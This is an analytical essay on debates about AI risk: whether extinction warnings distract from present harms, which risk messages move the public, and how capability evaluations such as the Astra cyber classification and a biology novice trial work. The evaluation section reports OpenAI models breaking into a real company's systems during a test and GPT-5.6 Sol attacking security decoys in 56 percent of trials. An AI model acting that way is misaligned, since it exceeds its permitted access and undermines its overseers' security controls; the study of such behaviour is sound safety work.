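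In every group of the June study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would surely have a greater impact than lost jobs. Perhaps many ratings were near the top of the scale, or people found extinction too unreal to judge.

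These experiments are good evidence about one brief exposure and much weaker evidence about a year of news. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. By 2024 many participants had probably met both kinds of story already. The ratings also allowed people to score everything highly, whereas distraction is about what happens when something has to give way. Hoes and Gilardi had collected rankings and offered a petition in earlier rounds, but their published test relies on the ratings. (Which messages lead people to act is a separate subject with its own experiments.)

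The control group read nothing, so the experiments test whether alarm about extinction reduces concern that people already have about present harms. Critics were also worried about what gets covered, as when an editor runs a story about extinction and drops one about a wrongful arrest. Readers can't worry about an arrest they never hear about, even if they are able to worry about both problems at once.

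Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is similarly cautious. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open how such talk affects funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Public concern about a harm may not help much if officials don't collect information about it.

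### Newspapers, budgets and legislatures

The fullest examination of these institutions is a philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the critics' argument from editorials and interviews. In this reconstruction, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer those discussions toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues examined whether each effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

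Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and made people worry about extinction at the same time. Executives were prominent among those giving warnings, but so were academics, and industries such as tobacco have usually gained influence while playing down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently talked about the future instead of the present. In February 2024, for example, Google suspended its Gemini image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. This example is weak, because a company can apologize publicly for a faulty product and still talk to legislators mainly about superintelligence. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the warnings serve companies'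 interests.

Their case on legislation is better. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, then vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialized systems might be just as dangerous. If the two kinds of bill were competing, the ones about present harms did better. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 did emphasize existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues argue that some problems need international agreement more than others, and they compare the event to a climate summit that discusses global warming but not habitat loss.

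That emphasis didn't last. A 2025 article from Brookings, an American think tank, noted that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at that year's summit in Paris. The article welcomed the change because resources were increasingly limited, but it also urged policymakers to understand the existential threat as systems become more general. The idea of a trade-off is therefore also held by people who don't dismiss the risk.

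Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings, both in Google searches and in grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in interest but not distraction, because interest in everything to do with AI was rising after ChatGPT, and ethics might have gained even more without the warnings. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so some decisions may have predated the warnings.

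The search data have a similar weakness. A researcher estimating the effect of extinction talk on other topics has to remove the effect of general excitement about AI, and a single news event can raise interest in several topics at once. One such estimate found a moderate fall in searches about copyright, a moderate rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, and little clear effect on most other topics. Counting articles about each subject before and after March 2023 would be a more direct test for media coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite research linking alarmist coverage in British newspapers to existential themes, but we can't tell from published articles which stories the newspapers left out.

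Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he had a stake in the question. Even so, Swoboda and colleagues accept that distraction could occur to some extent, especially if companies talk only about abstract future systems and play down current harms. They also describe a real conflict over remedies. Somebody worried about toxic language might spend money on cleaning a model's training data, while somebody worried about extinction might consider that money wasted. They are largely right that the critics asserted a causal link without demonstrating it. But much of the paper's evidence shows only that present harms still got attention, and the critics complained that those harms should have got more.

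### Two research communities

Researchers could be competing with one another for attention. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. They list the distraction argument as one source of the split. In their account, critics fear "deferred justice", in which help for people already suffering harm waits until somebody has dealt with speculative risks.

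The split is real but less stark than that percentage suggests. By the keyword count used to sort authors into camps, 51 percent of them had touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, and conclude that contact depends on a few people. Yet when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 percent of authors still accounted for 86 percent of the shortest paths between the groups, compared with 88 percent in the real network. So most of this dependence comes from how co-authorship works in general. A clearer sign of separation is that a chain of five collaborations connects only 17 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with about 22 percent under random labels.

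Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve conferences over six years. These totals are weak evidence that safety had not driven ethics out of the conferences, since two of the twelve specialize in ethics and a six-year total can hide a recent change.

Open hostility is rare in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,555 papers on how far they dealt with the other field's arguments, and checked 272 of the grades themselves. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, and most of those came from ethics. Some argued that worries about loss of control are based on abilities AI often lacks, and others argued that the focus on future threats hides harm that has already happened.

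Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their grades can't separate refusal from ordinary specialization. Someone who writes about bias in loan decisions may have no reason to mention extinction. The two fields also share several problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and people who deliberately misuse AI. A better benchmark could help both, which is a reason not to treat all research money as a contest between them. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, which they say may be one of the main causes of the confrontation.

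Present harms might be poorly documented for other reasons. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of researchers in both fields, found that structural barriers had prevented research with human participants. Finding out what an algorithm does to tenants or patients usually requires data from them, so such barriers would hinder this work even if nobody talked about extinction.

### How likely must a disaster be to deserve attention?

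If warnings about extinction do distract from present harms, whether that is a mistake depends on how serious the extinction risk is. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, accused *Nature* of ignoring a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before you can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one patient with a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people, because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person.

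Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. At those odds, a disaster that killed all eight billion people would still have an expected toll of 800. The comparison is crude, as he admits, partly because it isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI.

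One objection is that this rule lets anybody demand attention by describing a big enough catastrophe, however far-fetched. Price replies that the probabilities under discussion are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI. These estimates are opinions, with no record of accidents to base them on. Price thinks they differ only in degree from the shuttle engineers' warnings, which weren't based on large statistical trials either. But the engineers had designed the system they were warning about, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

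The rule is a good answer to the claim that a speculative risk deserves no attention, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis. An emergency room that admits every patient with chest pain has fewer beds for patients with broken legs, and the hospital still has to decide how many beds to set aside. Price himself wants researchers to work on short-term and long-term risks together, partly because decisions about current technology can limit what people can do later.

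Some critics think the probability of extinction is low enough to ignore for now. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that sixty years after Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody had observed machines that recursively improve themselves or strategically work against their makers, while job losses and concentrated power were obvious. It concludes that people should lower their estimate of near-term catastrophe. But for most of those sixty years no machine was capable of either behavior, so the relevant evidence comes from the last few years, when developers have had systems capable enough to be worth testing.

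## Which descriptions of AI risk move the public to act?

Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms, but campaigners also need people to sign, donate or vote. Two studies, one in the United States and one in Britain, compared descriptions of AI risk with the aim of getting people to act, and extinction came last in both. Jobs and children did best with Americans, and environmental damage did best with Britons. Organizations that want a public movement on AI ran both studies, and most of the evidence is what people say they would do. Still, the studies used different methods and agreed on extinction, so that result is probably not an accident of one survey. It is much less clear why extinction does badly.

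### Belief, worry, priority and action

Surveys about AI measure at least four things: whether people believe a risk is real, whether they worry about it, how high they rank it among other problems, and whether they do anything about it. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. A smoker, for example, may believe that cigarettes kill and worry about it but keep smoking.

After the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement in 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. Its polling, quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, also found that only 22 percent thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years, and that 72 percent worried little or not at all. If these figures describe the same public, at least 31 percent agreed with the statement but worried little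 or not at all about AI. These views are consistent, because people can want experts to deal with a problem so that they don't have to think about it themselves.

AI has low salience, which means that people rank it low compared with other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The results first appeared in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Sixty percent were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60 percent in several polls. Yet people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This ranking may understate their concern, since somebody who expects to lose work to AI might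 well choose "unemployment". Trippenbach and colleagues want to raise AI's salience because they think lobbyists and officials mostly decide the issues that voters rank low.

### Why people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the 2023 statement, and why. Its researchers then sorted the written answers of the 342 people who disagreed. An answer could contain more than one reason, and these were the most common:

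- Other problems are more important: 36 percent
- AI will not cause extinction: 23 percent
- AI is not a threat yet: 22 percent
- People will keep AI under control: 9 percent
- AI has benefits: 9 percent
- AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings: 5 percent
- The idea is science fiction: 3 percent

The most common objection was that other problems should come first, rather than that the risk isn't real. The statement's wording makes this objection likely because it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and some people who reject that comparison may still want governments to do something about AI. Many who raised the objection named climate change, which the statement leaves out. In the younger half of the group, 43 percent said that other problems came first, compared with 28 percent in the older half.

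Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, which is surprising given how many of Chubb and colleagues' interviewees blamed Hollywood. But people often don't know why they hold an opinion. Someone with the *Terminator* films in mind might write that extinction won't happen without mentioning them.

The public's "not yet" makes a similar point to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Many people gave it as a complete answer, as if a danger that doesn't exist yet needed no attention now. They may also have assumed there would be time to respond later, but few said so.

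### Choosing among eighteen messages

Rethink's survey explains some of the resistance to a single sentence, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared different descriptions. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 Americans using best–worst scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

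The survey showed people messages 63,780 times in total, or about 3,540 times for each message. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. For example, a message seen 3,540 times and picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score about +0.17. A score of zero means people picked the message as best as often as they picked it as worst. The survey was smaller than the total suggests, because each person accounts for 60 showings, and someone who cares about jobs will keep picking messages about jobs.

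The advantage of this method is that people can't give every message top marks, as they could in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest score. The paper's abstract exaggerates when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

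However, the scores are only relative. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. One theme would have come last even if every message had doubled the number of people willing to sign a petition, and jobs could have come first even if no message would have persuaded anyone to act. The researchers would have needed a group that read no message to tell these cases apart, and they didn't have one.

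Wording also matters, because with only three messages per theme, one message can change a theme's score considerably. A message about an AI therapist who made somebody doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style, and that messages about jobs and children did well however they presented them. But another writer might have produced three more effective messages about extinction.

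Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in their study signed anything, and people are poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with more than 350,000 Facebook users in which the advertisements for climate events that people said would motivate them were not the ones that did.

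Two of the paper's four writers worked at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for "responsible AI". The others came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say that warnings of extinction had alarmed them, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail. But they did have a strategy to defend, since Seismic was already saying three months before the test that people saw AI as a threat to their relationships and their children's work. The paper argues that campaigns on such subjects could lead to safety testing and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks, though it accepts that this might not happen.

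### A randomized trial in Britain

In a randomized trial reported in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives the main results. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

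In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab said it would divide people into groups and give each group a different harm to read about. This design is better than best–worst scaling for measuring a message's effect, because each person reads about one harm instead of choosing between it and five others. But the essay doesn't explain how the lab calculated its index. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act, and it could represent a small effect or none.

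More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. The essay presents this as proof that the results weren't hypothetical. The signatures are good evidence that many Britons will sign such a petition when shown one. But they don't show whether one description produced more signatures than another, because the essay doesn't give separate figures for people who read about extinction and people who read about the environment. The essay also misreports one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations, which is a reason for some caution about its summary of the trial.

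According to the essay, anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action, but studies of other causes suggest this is too simple. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports an experiment with 31,324 Americans in which anger, guilt, sadness, anxiety and hope all predicted engagement. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research in which outrage made people share petitions more widely. Wider sharing was associated with more signatures, but the direct effect of outrage on signing was negative. Angry people may also have already been inclined to act, in which case making other people angry wouldn't have the same result.

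The essay finds support for the trial in real protests. PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in one small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. But the campaigns differ in more than their subject. The people in Pennsylvania wanted to stop one building near their homes, which local officials could refuse. PauseAI wants governments to halt the most advanced AI research, and a march in London has little influence over a laboratory in California. Many opponents of data centers also object to noise and electricity bills, and would presumably object just as much if the computers ran something other than AI.

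The Social Change Lab wants a larger AI safety movement. In its proposal, the lab promised results that campaigners and funders could use immediately, and in an opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence (2025) it had already called for people who can talk about AI threats "in human terms". Its founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and environmental harm came top of the lab's index. But the lab registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

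### Why jobs won in one study and not the other

The two studies covered different themes. The American messages didn't include the environment, which ranked first in Britain. Children ranked second in America but had no separate entry in the British index. If the American study had included the environment, jobs might well have ranked second there too.

The two studies also measured different things. Americans chose the messages they found compelling, while Britons reported how willing they were to act. This difference may matter for messages about jobs. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People with these views could consistently choose the message about jobs without ever writing to a politician.

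King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten Britons were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. If worry led directly to action, the message about jobs should have done better in the British trial. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine stopping a data center than stopping their employer from buying software.

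National differences may also have played a part. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that, in a large international study, telling people about the scientific consensus raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. The timing also differed, and the British researchers noticed more anger about child safety in the week when a scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. A campaigner in a third country would need another test to know whether to talk about jobs or water.

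### Hearing the whole argument

A short message can't explain why anyone expects AI to kill everybody. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard the case at length from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

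*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely 89 people thought AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved only from one range to the next. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

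Most of the movement came from people who had known little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

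Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to follow the counterarguments, but a sample of two people is too small to support that. The experts may instead have already heard the arguments.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and they started out far more worried than most people. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. No second audience heard a different talk, so we can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering in a room where someone had just made it. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported the results.

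The survey is some evidence that people unfamiliar with the subject can understand the argument. But it measured only belief and stated priority, and agreement with the statement rose only from 93 to 96 percent because it had little room to rise. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people cared more about AI than about housing or war, or check whether anyone later wrote to Congress.

### Do people avoid the thought of death?

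Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. They acknowledge that all three reasons come from research on other subjects, and that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. Their message test compared themes, so it could show which themes did worst but not why.

One explanation is that people push away reminders of death. According to terror management theory, a psychological theory, people reminded of dying defend their self-esteem and worldview, and so play down or reject the message. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab made a similar point to Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement*, calling AI risk and climate change "things which are too terrifying to contemplate".

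The results fit this explanation badly. Messages about children came second, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots, which is also a painful reminder of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also beat those about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a film that mobilized the public. They reply that nuclear war was familiar, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the Second World War. Familiarity may explain the film's success, but this reply doesn't address the role that reminders of death are supposed to play.

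An experiment on fear also counts against the theory. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a survey of 1,200 Americans, some of whom read an article about how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One version was only frightening, another emphasized promising ways to reduce the risk, and a third combined the two. The frightening version increased how serious people thought the risk was and made them more inclined to look for information and discuss the subject, which they would be unlikely to do if they were pushing the thought away. However, they might have pushed it away a week later, when they were no longer being paid to think about it.

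Trippenbach and colleagues also blame people's poor intuition about exponential growth. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and keep doubling, the last square needs about nine quintillion grains, and almost everybody guesses far too low. People who underestimate growth like this might not see how self-improving AI could become dangerous within a few years. The common answer that AI is "not yet" a threat fits this explanation. But the bias matters only if AI's abilities would grow exponentially, and people who understand exponential growth disagree about whether they will. None of the studies here tested whether explaining exponential growth makes people more willing to act.

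The remaining explanation is that extinction by AI is too far from anything people have experienced. It fits the rankings best, since most people have some experience of work or childhood. However, the psychological effect that Trippenbach and colleagues cite is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which doesn't show that they are more likely to act on it by, for example, signing a petition. The people who responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children were also over 65 with grown-up children, and many of them must have been retired. People without children also ranked the children theme second. They seem to have been thinking about other people, and according to the essay on the British trial, concern for others was one of the things that moved people to act there.

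Research on climate change also suggests that a problem doesn't have to be immediate or personal to move people to act. Sinclair (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 ways of encouraging action on 7,624 people. Emphasizing social relevance worked best for getting people to share articles and petitions, while getting them to think about the future worked best across a wide range of actions, including donating and volunteering. If that carries over to AI, a distant danger could still move people to act once they had imagined it.

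There are simpler explanations than these. Many people think AI is unlikely to cause extinction, so it's reasonable for them not to campaign about it. Others may believe the warning but not know what to do about it. In the experiment with the three articles, the hopeful one increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think regulation would work. A message about extinction that also named a law people could demand might do better than the ones researchers have tried. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same warning, naming the law to only one group, and comparing how many people in each sign a petition.

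## How did capability evaluations change the claim about danger?

Many of the Americans who rejected the 2023 extinction statement said that AI was not a threat yet. Advocates could reply only with arguments, because the machines they were warning about did not exist. Capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified and often dangerous task, let them make claims about existing models. A company can say that its new model breaks into well-protected web browsers, so only vetted people may use it for that kind of work. This is a much smaller claim than saying that a superintelligence could destroy us, but other people can test whether it is wrong.

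### From a scenario to a safeguard

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described the approach that companies later adopted. It came out in the same month as the extinction statement and had 21 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the statement, and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It called for developers to find out whether a model was capable of causing such harm and, separately, whether it was inclined to.

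In practice, a capability evaluation has five steps:

1. Threat scenario: researchers describe how the harm could happen. For example, someone with little training follows a chatbot's instructions and makes a known virus.
2. Measurable task: they choose a part of the scenario that they can test safely, such as explaining why a laboratory procedure failed.
3. Best performance: they get the model to do as well as it can by improving the instructions, giving it tools, training it further or turning off its safety filters.
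4. Threshold: they compare the result with a level of ability that the developer has described beforehand.
5. Response: if the model reaches that level, the developer applies stronger safeguards, delays the release or stops training.

The third step is easy to underrate. A model may fail a test because the testers used it badly, or because it refused to help when a determined user could have persuaded it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Any assessment made before then would have underestimated the danger.

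Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own. This assumption lets people agree that a model is dangerous without agreeing about what goals it might have. Someone who thinks rogue AI is science fiction can still accept that a criminal might use a model that writes cyberweapons.

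Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both linked levels of ability to safeguards. Perrigo (2025) reported in *Time* that Anthropic had pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could constrain them, and that the pledge faced its first real test in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In internal tests, Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. In its *System card* (2025) for the model, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would give novices significant help, though it had not concluded that it would. The company released the model with stronger safeguards.

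This rule is sensible if a mistake could kill many people, but it's easy to misread. A newspaper reader who learns that a company has added protections against biological weapons may assume the company has shown that its model can help make one.

According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the version of its policy that the company adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on regular reports about overall risk.

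### What "Critical" means for Astra

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. Seven months later it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working code to exploit them.
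- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Security researchers call a previously unknown flaw a zero-day, because the software's makers have had no days to fix it. A model that could find many zero-days would give an ordinary criminal an ability that used to require a rare team of specialists.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had them. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. But the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed only between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome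 browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tried Astra on harder targets. In a well-protected browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the computer once the browser opened a single file. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

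This is strong evidence that Astra can do dangerous things to real software. It's less clear that Astra fits the definition exactly, because the definition requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI's examples are a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to decide how far to generalize from them. It also tested Astra with the access it gives to approved security workers. That is the right way to measure a model's best performance, but it doesn't show what an ordinary subscriber could do.

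OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In a test of attempts to trick models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI added separate filters, monitored accounts and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

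OpenAI also tested what Astra was inclined to do, after other OpenAI models had broken into a real company's systems during a test. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoys around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. By these measures, the new model was much more capable of causing harm but less inclined to cause it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test capability and inclination separately because the two can differ in this way.

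Outsiders can partly check claims like these. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI combined scores from several cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that critics had accused the company of overselling, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. An index like this shows whether a model is unusually good, but not whether it has crossed a particular company's threshold.

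### Biological weapons and 153 novices

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that background. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

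Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 decision is cautious, since Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as able to help. In its report on Mythos 5.1, another recent model, the company says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold. On CB-2, experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed.

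In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. That verdict doesn't show whether such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic had been less sure about some earlier models, and described the same verdict on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on experts' experience of working with it. Outsiders would find this harder to repeat than an automated test.

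Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this more directly by putting novices in a laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make is not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

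Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

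Written tests had made models look more dangerous than this, partly because experts write the questions. Unlike an expert, a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped, though. Sixty-nine percent of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Fewer people finished than they had hoped, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling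 of the odds of completing the core tasks.

Opus 4 was one of the models these novices could use. Anthropic had added safeguards to it a month before the trial began because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people like them. The trial suggests that the help was modest at most, so the fear behind those safeguards was probably exaggerated for that model. That doesn't make adding them a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide whether it was safe to assume that the model wouldn't help, and nobody had yet run a trial this large.

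The results are much weaker evidence about Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2, which came out more than a year after the trial ended, and they don't show what a patient group with some laboratory experience could do. But the trial gave participants a stocked laboratory and didn't ask them to obtain dangerous materials or spread anything, so a real attacker would face obstacles that these novices did not. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with current models and more people, or for longer.

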